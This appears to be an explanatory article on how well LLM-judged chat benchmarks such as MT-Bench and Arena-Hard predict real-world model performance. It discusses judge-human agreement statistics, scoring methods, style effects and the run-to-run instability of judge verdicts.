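# How well MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and similar benchmarks predict the production performance of language models

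## What MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and production performance are

MT-Bench and Arena-Hard are benchmarks for chat models, the large language models (LLMs) that answer people's requests in ordinary prose. Each consists of a fixed set of prompts and a second language model, the LLM judge, which scores the answers or picks the better of two. A research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, released MT-Bench in 2023 and Arena-Hard in 2024. A full run cost between $10 and $25 at 2024 prices. Developers use the scores to choose a model for a product or check whether a round of training has helped.

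A developer's ultimate concern is usually production performance, meaning how well a model serves its users in a live product, as measured by outcomes such as tasks resolved, suggestions accepted or users retained. Neither MT-Bench nor Arena-Hard measures this directly or tests long conversations. MT-Bench has two scripted turns per question and Arena-Hard has one, so a model that loses track of a support chat by the eighth message would not score lower on either benchmark for it.

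### Why LLM judges came into use

Before 2023, people usually compared language models by their exam scores. The best-known exam, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across dozens of academic and professional subjects. It has an answer key, so a short program can grade the answers.

Developers were training base models, which only continue a text, further on conversations to make chat models. Users strongly preferred the chat models, but MMLU scores often did not distinguish them from base models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrated the problem with LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, and Vicuna-13B, a version of it that the same researchers had trained on conversations. Both models correctly answered a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. A follow-up then asked for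 three examples of how this affects daily life. Vicuna wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. LLaMA produced a numbered list that repeated, with small variations, that the money supply increases.

Vicuna's answer was clearly better, and GPT-4, which Zheng and colleagues used as the judge, preferred it. But GPT-4 gave accuracy as one of its reasons, and the answer wasn't entirely accurate. Vicuna wrote that bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, when they normally push them down.

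The same paper has figures for a wider set of models. These three are within about a point of each other on MMLU:

| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, base model | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B, trained on instructions | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations | 47.1 | 6.00 |

The right-hand column contains GPT-4's grades, so the table establishes only that these grades show a difference where MMLU scores do not. Finding out whether people see the same difference requires human votes.

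Zheng and colleagues also trained a version of Vicuna-7B on only about 3,000 conversations. It scored 5.95 on MT-Bench, against 2.74 for the LLaMA-7B model it started from, but its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They explained that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly, without teaching it much else. This result favours the benchmark if users were missing that style, but it is also an early sign that a large gain in score can come with a small gain in knowledge.

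A strong model is an appealing substitute for human graders, who are slow and expensive. Older automatic methods count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which works badly when a question has many good answers.

### How MT-Bench works

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Zheng and colleagues wrote them by hand, each with an opening request and a follow-up. One maths question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for an x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) is 0, a model that answers the opening request correctly can use x = 2 to answer the follow-up. A writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

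The follow-up is the same whatever the model answered. No user reacts to a mistake, asks for clarification or changes their mind.

GPT-4 grades each of the model's two answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and require a short explanation before the score. When grading the follow-up, GPT-4 sees the whole conversation. When Zheng and colleagues split the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble locating the earlier answer that a follow-up referred to. For maths, they added a reference solution, because seeing a model's wrong answer could mislead GPT-4 even on problems it solved correctly when asked separately.

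The final score is the plain average of 160 grades, 20 from each category, so a model that improves by a full point on every coding answer gains only 0.125 overall. A company building a coding assistant would care a lot about that improvement but could easily miss it in the final score.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge compares two models' answers side by side. They chose to grade each answer on its own for the benchmark because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. However, these grades are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes, so an MT-Bench score means little without the judge's name and version.

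### Chatbot Arena and the Bradley-Terry model

Arena-Hard takes both its prompts and its scoring method from Chatbot Arena, a public site that the same researchers opened in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors who cannot decide may keep chatting, but few do. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 243,000 conversations with some 90,000 users by January 2024, with an average of 1.3 turns per conversation. So most of the votes, which are later used to evaluate Arena-Hard, compare a single answer from each model.

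The site is now called Arena and covers much more than chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists models joining separate boards for text, vision, code and agents. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model must be available to the general public through open weights, a public API or a public service, with an exception for early releases that visitors can try on the site itself. A team that has adapted a model privately for its own product therefore cannot get a public ranking this way. It needs an offline evaluation such as Arena-Hard, which scores models on a fixed set of tasks without live users.

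To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It assigns each language model a strength, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_j)}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with a baseline model, and model B wins 75% of its comparisons with the same baseline. Set the baseline's strength at 0. A's odds against the baseline are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, so A's strength is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. B's odds are 3 to 1, so its strength is about 1.10. The difference is 0.69, and the formula gives B a 67% chance of beating A, although nobody has compared the two directly.

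Giving each model a single strength is convenient, but it assumes that people rank models the same way across tasks, which may not be true. If people prefer model A for code and model B for letters, a single strength averages those preferences over whatever mix of prompts was submitted.

Until December 2023 the site used Elo ratings, a chess system that updates a player's rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players because they improve over time. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, explained in its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it switched to a single calculation over all the votes because most language models stay the same once released, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter. The new calculation counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. LMSYS also warned that companies can change a hosted model without notice, and it began to rate dated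 versions separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152.

Arena still rescales its published scores to look like chess ratings, a step it describes as cosmetic. On the chess scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In the December 2023 table, GPT-4-Turbo scored 1217 and the June version of GPT-4 scored 1153. That 64-point gap gives GPT-4-Turbo an expected win rate of about 59%, so users comparing the two would have preferred the lower-ranked model around four times in ten.

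### How Arena-Hard-Auto works

Strictly, Arena-Hard is a procedure for picking good test prompts out of live traffic, and Arena-Hard-Auto is the benchmark it produced, but most people call both Arena-Hard. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, prompts in languages other than English, and multi-turn conversations. Arena-Hard is therefore a single-turn benchmark, in which a model gives one answer to each prompt. They list this as a limitation and attribute it to the scarcity of multi-turn data in crowdsourced collections.

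Next they grouped the prompts by topic. An embedding model converted each prompt into a list of numbers, such that prompts on similar subjects get similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then checked every prompt against seven criteria:

- specificity
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

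A prompt's quality score is the number of criteria it meets. In the examples accompanying LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), "hello" meets none and "what is cake" meets only real-world application. Li and colleagues' example of a prompt that meets all seven criteria is a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video.

They discarded prompts scoring below 6 and topics averaging below 5, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics, for a total of 500. (The benchmark's original announcement, LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, gives the topic cut-off as 6.) They checked GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 200 prompts against the majority label from three other models, without using any human labels, and found 85.6% agreement.

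Arena-Hard uses hard prompts because easy ones don't tell models apart. When Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each quality score, a stronger model's lead over a weaker one grew as the score rose. Selecting hard prompts makes the test efficient but the sample unusual. In a separate count of over 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, scored by GPT-3.5-Turbo, only 17.9% reached 6 or more, and the rest would not have qualified. If a product's traffic is more like the rest, with plenty of simple requests that any decent model handles, users may hardly notice the difference between two models that are far apart on Arena-Hard.

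The model under test answers all 500 prompts, and the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In the original version, the baseline was GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 release of GPT-4, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt, then chooses one of five verdicts: A much better, A better, about equal, B better, or B much better. It does this twice per prompt, giving 1,000 verdicts per model, and the answers swap positions the second time because LLM judges tend to favour one position, often the first.

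Arena-Hard counts a strong verdict as three wins, a slight one as one, and a tie as half. If a model gets one strong win, four slight wins, one tie and four slight losses, an ordinary count gives it 5.5 out of 10, or 55%, while the weighted count gives it 7.5 out of 12, or 62.5%. LMSYS adopted the extra weight because it separates models better, but it also means that an Arena-Hard "win rate" isn't quite the share of answers the judge preferred.

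The Bradley-Terry model turns these results into strengths, and then into a win rate against the baseline, which scores exactly 50 by construction. On the first leaderboard Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4 and Llama-2-70B-chat 11.6. With every comparison involving the same baseline, the fitted win rate is simply the weighted share of wins, so at this stage the formula adds little. It becomes useful when someone wants to adjust for other influences on the verdict. Style control, which removes the effect of answer length and formatting from a ranking, works by adding terms to the difference in strengths:

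$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_j + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

Here z records how the two answers differ in length and in their use of headers, bold type and lists, and γ (gamma) records how much each difference sways the judge. Before a final normalisation, the length difference is the gap between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The remaining strengths estimate how the models would compare if they all wrote in the same style.

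### Version 2.0

Arena-Hard 2.0, released in 2025, replaced the prompts, the baseline and the judges. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), which draws on the released code and data, describes a hard split of 500 prompts, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics. The baseline is o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The judge still writes its own answer before giving a verdict and compares each pair of answers in both orders.

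Arena-Hard 2.0 has two recommended judges. According to Yorke, the project's documentation treats Gemini 2.5, combined with style control, as the official judge, but people who use OpenAI's interface may choose GPT-4.1, which is the default in the code Yorke ran. Two teams can therefore both report an "Arena-Hard 2.0" score and have used different judges, with or without the adjustment for style. Scores from the original Arena-Hard and version 2.0 aren't comparable, because 50 means parity with GPT-4-0314 in the original and with o3-mini in version 2.0.

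The prompts have also narrowed in subject, from mostly technical in the original set to only code and maths in the hard split. The hard split is a reasonable sample for a programming tool, but it has very little to do with the work of an assistant that handles returns for a clothing shop.

### What a score might be evidence of

Arena-Hard's creators explicitly wanted it to forecast model performance. LMSYS wrote that developers expect a benchmark to give "some confidence bound on what a model's real world performance will be". Li and colleagues called Arena-Hard-Auto a "fast, reliable predictor of downstream model performance". In both cases, they checked the forecast against the Chatbot Arena ranking.

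Chatbot Arena's votes come from real people who choose their own prompts, unlike the judgments in most benchmarks. But each vote records only which of two responses looked better to someone at the time. Production performance depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether the code ran, whether the customer had to call back, or whether the subscriber stayed. It also depends on things a judge never sees, such as response time, and on everything a company adds to the model, including its instructions, documents and tools.

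People who cite a benchmark score may have any of four claims in mind, each reaching further than the one before:

1. The judge agrees with people on an answer. Given two answers to a prompt, it picks the one that people would pick.
2. The benchmark ranks models as people do. A list of models ordered by score matches a list ordered by human votes.
3. The ranking holds in a given product. The higher-scoring model also does better with that product's users and tasks.
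4. A gain in score predicts a gain in the product. If a new version scores five points higher, the developer can expect more tasks resolved or more users retained, and can say roughly how many more.

Evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for the next. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 52 of 100 comparisons, and a judge matches the human verdict in 85 of them. If the 15 mismatches all favour B, perhaps because B writes longer answers, the judge gives A only 37 wins and the ranking flips. Claim 2 is then false even though claim 1 looks well supported. Conversely, a judge that errs often can still rank models correctly if it errs equally in both directions.

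Claim 3 also depends on whose preferences and which tasks are considered. A ranking that matches the votes of a public website's visitors can still be wrong for a law firm. The most direct test is an A/B test, in which a company gives random halves of its users different versions of the product and compares the outcomes. Companies seldom publish the results, and a result from one product is only limited evidence about another.

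A team relies on claim 4 when it tunes a model to raise its score. The claim can be false even when the ranking is right, because a win rate measures how often the judge preferred the model's answer to the baseline's, not whether either answer was good enough. If both answers solve the user's problem, the judge may still prefer one, so the win rate can rise without the model solving more problems.

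## Human labels compared with judge verdicts

The claim that a judge picks the answer people would pick is the easiest of the four to test. Researchers collect human verdicts on pairs of answers, ask a language model for its verdicts on the same pairs, and count the matches. In the best-known result, from the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on AI emotional support, still uses the 2023 human figures as the reference point for its own judges, although its task and raters are quite different.

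### The MT-Bench agreement study

Zheng and colleagues collected answers to all 80 questions from three commercial models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1), LLaMA-13B, and two models trained from LLaMA-13B (Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B). They recruited 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, and counted them as experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers. Each labeller compared pairs of answers on at least 20 questions and chose the better answer or a tie, for a total of about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

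The 85% and 81% figures leave out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 matched a person's verdict on the opening questions 66% of the time, and two people matched each other 63% of the time. On the follow-up questions, the rates were 66% for GPT-4 and a person and 67% for two people.

Leaving out ties reduces the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person on the opening questions to the 859 in which both picked a winner. The published counts imply that the two picked opposite answers in roughly 10% of all comparisons, and that only one of them declared a tie in another 24%. Most disagreements were therefore about whether either answer was better, which is often what a developer wants to know about two similar models.

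Excluding ties can also make a weak judge look strong. Claude-v1 also agreed with people 85% of the time without ties, but only 54% of the time with them, largely because it often changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

GPT-4's lead over people (85% to 81%) is less impressive than it sounds, because of how agreement between individuals works. Suppose each person picks the more popular answer nine times in ten. Two people then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with them 90% of the time. A judge can therefore beat the human figure just by being less erratic than a single voter. Zheng and colleagues recognised this and calculated how often the majority verdict matched an individual's vote, which is the most that any judge could achieve. It was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 was 5 points short of this ceiling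 without ties and 15 points short with them. (The ceiling is somewhat generous, since each person's own vote helps to form the majority.)

When a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better, but the result doesn't show whether GPT-4's explanations corrected labellers or only persuaded them, because those who already agreed with GPT-4 saw no equally fluent argument for the other answer.

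### Agreement on closely matched models

When Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair of models, again without ties, it rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models were very unequal on the whole, with MT-Bench scores from 2.61 for LLaMA-13B to 8.99 for GPT-4. Almost any judge can tell those two apart, and every such pair raises the average agreement.

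Someone choosing a model for a product has usually already ruled out models as weak as LLaMA-13B and is comparing two or three good candidates. The relevant agreement rate between judge and human is therefore closer to 70% than to 85%, and random guessing would give 50%.

Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 55% of comparisons, and the judge matches 70% of their votes, whichever model they chose. The judge then prefers A in 52% of comparisons (0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3). A's lead shrinks from ten points to four, and a developer needs about six times as many prompts to detect it with the same confidence. This example assumes that the judge's errors favour neither model, and errors that favour one can be more misleading.

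### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

With ties there are three possible verdicts. If raters use them equally often, chance agreement is one third, and GPT-4's 66% becomes (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.49. Without ties there are two verdicts and chance agreement is one half, so 85% becomes (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. The same calculation for the other results on the opening questions gives:

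| Raters compared | Agreement with ties | Kappa | Agreement without ties | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Two people | 63% | 0.45 | 81% | 0.62 |
| Claude-v1 and a person | 54% | 0.31 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Majority of people and a person | 81% | 0.72 | 90% | 0.80 |

These are approximations, because a proper kappa calculates p_e from how often each rater used each verdict. That matters when one verdict dominates, because a judge that always picked the experts' usual verdict would have fairly high raw agreement but a kappa of zero. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of 100 samples and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. Those kappas imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini. Both were compared with the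 same expert verdicts, so Gemini must have favoured the experts' usual verdict more than GPT-5-Thinking did.

### Twenty-one judges in 2026

Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but their agreement with the MT-Bench labels has barely changed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models from nine providers on three sets of labelled pairs: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with their human labels, 350 pairs from JudgeBench in which only one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench with one answer marked as better.

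On MT-Bench, kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, and the 2023 judge GPT-4 would have fitted in near the top. On JudgeBench the same models ranged from 0.27 to 0.88:

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.49 | 0.88 |

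On MT-Bench alone, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 look equally good as judges. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. One likely reason for the narrow range of MT-Bench scores is that the labels are noisy. Two people agree at a kappa of about 0.45, which limits how much higher a better judge can score. Another is that newer judges notice errors that the labellers missed, which lowers their agreement with the labels. The scores alone can't separate these explanations.

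Norman and colleagues also turned off or restricted step-by-step reasoning in the models that use it, to keep the comparison even. Judges that reason at length may do better, especially on JudgeBench.

The paper's main claim is that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench because it ignores chance, but chance can explain only about half of that gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511, a gap of 34 points. The paper's definition of raw agreement excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while its explanation of kappa assumes three verdicts and a chance level of one third. At that level, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. With two verdicts and a chance level of one half, it would give 0.70, which is still well above 0.511.

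The numbers are consistent if kappa was calculated with ties included. With chance agreement at one-third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% raw agreement, almost exactly what GPT-4 achieved with ties in 2023. On that reading, about 17 points of the gap come from including ties and about 16 from correcting for chance. RewardBench offers a check because every pair has a better answer. Gemini's 95.6% raw agreement on it should give a kappa of 0.91, and the paper reports 0.90.

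Reporting kappa is still good practical advice, but the claim that "85% agreement really means 0.48" is wrong. A team has to calculate both raw agreement and kappa on the same items to know how much of its judge's agreement is due to chance.

### Agreement with domain experts

A judge's agreement with graduate students about travel blogs is weak evidence that it can assess a discharge summary. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges on medical tasks. Thirteen reported how often the judge agreed with experts, with rates from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. Ten reported a kappa, ranging from 0.59 to 0.88. These results are fairly good, but they could overstate typical agreement if teams are less likely to use a judge and publish when it agrees poorly with experts.

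Much of the spread comes from differences between tasks. Agreement was 89% when the judge checked individual facts in hospital summaries, but 73% on mental-health counselling, where the criteria are more subjective. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A paper could reasonably report either figure as "agreement with experts". In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it validated ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 when researchers had altered them. Hospitals usually want a judge so that it can catch errors, but a judge that does well on typical material may still miss deliberate ones.

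Outside medicine, several teams have found that a judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and judges marked whether answers to 101 professional tasks met specific criteria. GPT-4.1 had an average kappa of 0.61 with the experts, and the experts had 0.59 with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores correlated at 0.57 with each other and at 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's, and the paper concludes that this supports using the model as a judge. But in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's grades on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the examining committee's.

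A judge's agreement with experts is weaker evidence of its quality when the experts barely agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had five participants judge each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge matched an individual participant's verdict 68% of the time, and two participants matched each other 58% of the time. If each participant picks the more popular report 70% of the time, two of them will agree 58% of the time, and a judge that always picks the more popular report will match them 70% of the time. So the judge may well be tracking a weak consensus. With only ten pairs, its true rate of agreement with individual participants could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

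It also matters which people supply the labels. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares how experts, crowd workers and two LLM judges rate summaries. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle rating scales and more than two raters. On whether a summary was consistent with its source, the judge Gemma 3 had an alpha of 0.65 with the experts, while the crowd workers had −0.35, which is worse than chance. Both judges also agreed more with the experts than with the crowd on coherence and relevance, but not on fluency, where both the judges and the crowd had negative agreement with the experts. A team that validated these judges against the crowd workers would have rejected them for disagreeing with labels that the experts also disagreed with.

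### Items on which people disagree

Human raters can disagree because one of them made a mistake or because the question has more than one defensible answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples of the second kind from ratings of helpfulness, relevance and even factuality, where the right rating depends on how a rater reads the instructions. Researchers usually combine the ratings into an average or a majority verdict and treat that as the truth, which makes the judge look better than the people it is compared with.

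He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured the effect on three software tasks. In one, nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. The judge, Mistral Large, had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median rating, while the students had an alpha of 0.23 with each other. This usual comparison favours the judge, because a median of nine ratings is much less noisy than one student's rating. When the researchers instead compared each student with the median of the other eight, the human figure rose to 0.40, which was higher than the judge's, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

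A second problem arises when researchers look only at disputed items. Human agreement on those items is low because they were chosen for disagreement. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-Turbo seemed far better than people at judging whether a summary covered the content. He et al. then put a human rater in the judge's role and selected items on which the other two raters disagreed. The human "judge" beat the other raters by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-Turbo beat them by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items. Since an ordinary human rater shows the same advantage, it can't be evidence that GPT-4-Turbo is a superhuman judge.

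In fair comparisons, the best judges from the original studies scored lower overall than people on all three tasks. Newer models weren't consistently better. When judging how well a programmer's note describes a code change, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.45 and 0.54, above GPT-4's 0.41 but below the human score of 0.65. When judging how well the note explains the reason for the change, they scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below GPT-4's 0.75. The newer models used prompts that other researchers had chosen for older ones, which may have lowered their scores.

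The distortion also appears in emotional support, which *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covers. When rating endorsement, two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.40, while two LLM judges agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. The paper warns against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts. When rating how soothing a reply was, the experts agreed well with each other, at 0.80, and the judges' agreement with the experts was lower than that.

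*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tests whether a judge's uncertainty can identify disputed items for people to review. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human votes each, it measures how the judge spreads its probability across possible verdicts. The spread was only weakly related to how much people disagreed, so a confident verdict is poor evidence that people would be unanimous.

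### Whether matching people is enough

The argument for accepting an LLM judge that matches human agreement is that open-ended questions have no answer key, so human preference is the best available standard. Without the judge, a developer would hire people and treat competent labellers as interchangeable. If the judge agrees with a labeller as often as a second labeller would, using the judge instead doesn't reduce accuracy. The judge is also much cheaper, so the developer can test more prompts.

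This is convincing evidence that a judge can replace one labeller, but not that it can replace a hundred. A hundred people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when their votes are added up. A single judge may make the same mistake on every prompt, in which case adding prompts makes the wrong result look more certain.

A more serious objection is that a judge can agree with people who prefer a wrong answer. In one of Zheng and colleagues' own examples, a puzzle states that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, so bananas must cost more than both. Two models answered that this was false. GPT-4 called both answers accurate and preferred the one that explained the supposed contradiction more concisely. A person skimming the answers might well have preferred the same one, and the study would have counted the match as a success for GPT-4.

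*JudgeBench* (2024) starts from this objection, arguing that crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to factual and logical correctness on difficult tasks. It therefore uses pairs of answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, labelled by which answer is right. At the time, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. In the 2026 results, strong judges are good at this task, so the objection now applies more to how people validate judges than to what judges can do. A developer who picks a judge by its agreement with human votes could easily choose Llama 3.3 70B over Claude Sonnet 4, which scored slightly lower on MT-Bench but had more than twice the kappa on JudgeBench.

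In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) treat agreement with human labels as evidence of convergent validity, a social science term meaning that one measurement matches another that people already accept. This agreement is useful only if the human labels are sound, and Chehbouni and colleagues point out that researchers often give labellers vague or inconsistent instructions. Convergent validity differs from predictive validity, which means that a measurement forecasts something observable that people care about, such as a model's performance in production.

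Users can prefer less correct work even when it addresses their own problems. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a site where people submitted their own data and voted between two complete analyses by anonymous models. Three recent LLM judges matched the users' votes on 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons. Because users had to pick a winner, this agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.33.

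Users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the judges. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 41% of these cases, and the judges did so in 68% to 78%. The sample is small, and the judges decided which report was more correct, which favors them in this comparison. But the pattern is plausible, since a flawed statistical test is much harder to spot than a missing chart.

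Whether the developer should want the judge to agree with users' votes depends on the product. If people keep paying for reports they find clear and attractive, the votes may predict retention better, even with their errors. If the company promises sound analysis and a customer will eventually act on the numbers, a judge that disagrees with a third of the votes could be more useful than one that agrees with nearly all of them.

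## Experiments that change the judge or the style of the answer

To find out what influences a judge's verdicts, researchers keep the question and both answers fixed, change one thing that shouldn't matter, and count how many verdicts change. The judge's agreement with people doesn't reveal these influences. The experiments don't need human labels. If a judge prefers answer A, but prefers B when the order of the answers is swapped, one of its verdicts must be wrong, whichever answer is better.

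These experiments can show that a judge is unreliable, but not that it is reliable. For example, a judge that always chose the answer whose first letter comes earlier in the alphabet would never change its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped.

### Rerunning with nothing changed

Every other experiment depends on this one, because if a judge's verdicts vary on identical input, they will also seem to vary in response to whatever the researcher alters. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely next word, so the same input should always give the same verdict.

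Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a hosted model's verdicts fully repeatable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The likely cause is that providers process many users' requests together, which slightly alters the rounding in the arithmetic. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the judge produces, and the rest of its reasoning then differs too.

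In October 2026, Yorke measured how much Arena-Hard 2.0 results vary when the same judge compares the same answers again. The test used the benchmark's 500 hard prompts and fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini (the candidate) and o3-mini (the baseline). GPT-4.1 judged every pair in both orders at temperature zero, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win for the candidate, a win for the baseline or a tie. Three identical runs gave similar total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, where 50 means parity, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between any two runs.

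The total is much steadier than the verdicts because the changes go in both directions. Between the first two runs 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in the candidate's favour and 49 in the baseline's, which leaves a net movement of seven prompts out of nearly 500. If each change is equally likely to favour either model, the typical imbalance grows only with the square root of the number of changes. A benchmark with four times as many prompts would have four times as many changed verdicts but only about twice the imbalance, so its total would be steadier still. A single verdict has nothing to cancel against. (The total still moved by 1.2 points between those two runs, because some changes were larger than others and some verdicts became stronger or weaker without changing the winner.)

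A one-point change in score can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. When Yorke scored the three runs by Arena-Hard's own method, alongside published judgments of 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. Several models with nearby ranks scored within about two points of it. A team that ran the benchmark once could honestly have reported either 7th or 11th place.

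Most of the changes occurred on close calls. Prompts that a separate run had scored as an exact tie changed outcome 43% of the time, compared with about 5% for the most decisive prompts. Some of this instability is harmless, since the two answers may be about equally good. But on one programming problem with three worked examples, the candidate's program failed all three while the baseline's passed them all. GPT-4.1 decisively preferred the failing program in a May run, then reversed its verdict in an August rerun. This single case doesn't show how often a changed verdict is a plain error.

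Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that verdicts changed less often on the original Arena-Hard than in Yorke's test. Each of four judges compared ten models with the baseline ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts between runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.13%. Across both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which also compares answers with a baseline model's, the highest rate for any judge was 9.7%. Yorke's rate is probably higher partly because the two models were chosen for being evenly matched and each outcome depended on two verdicts, either of which could change.

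The judges also differed in how repeatable their rankings were. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. With the two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed between roughly half of all pairs of runs. A team therefore has to measure repeatability for the judge it uses.

Repeating the run is only a partial remedy. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models, depending on the benchmark, were too small to be statistically reliable. Ayyagari attributed this mainly to the limited number of prompts, so even a perfectly repeatable judge could not have reliably ranked those models.

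### Changing the instructions or the judge model

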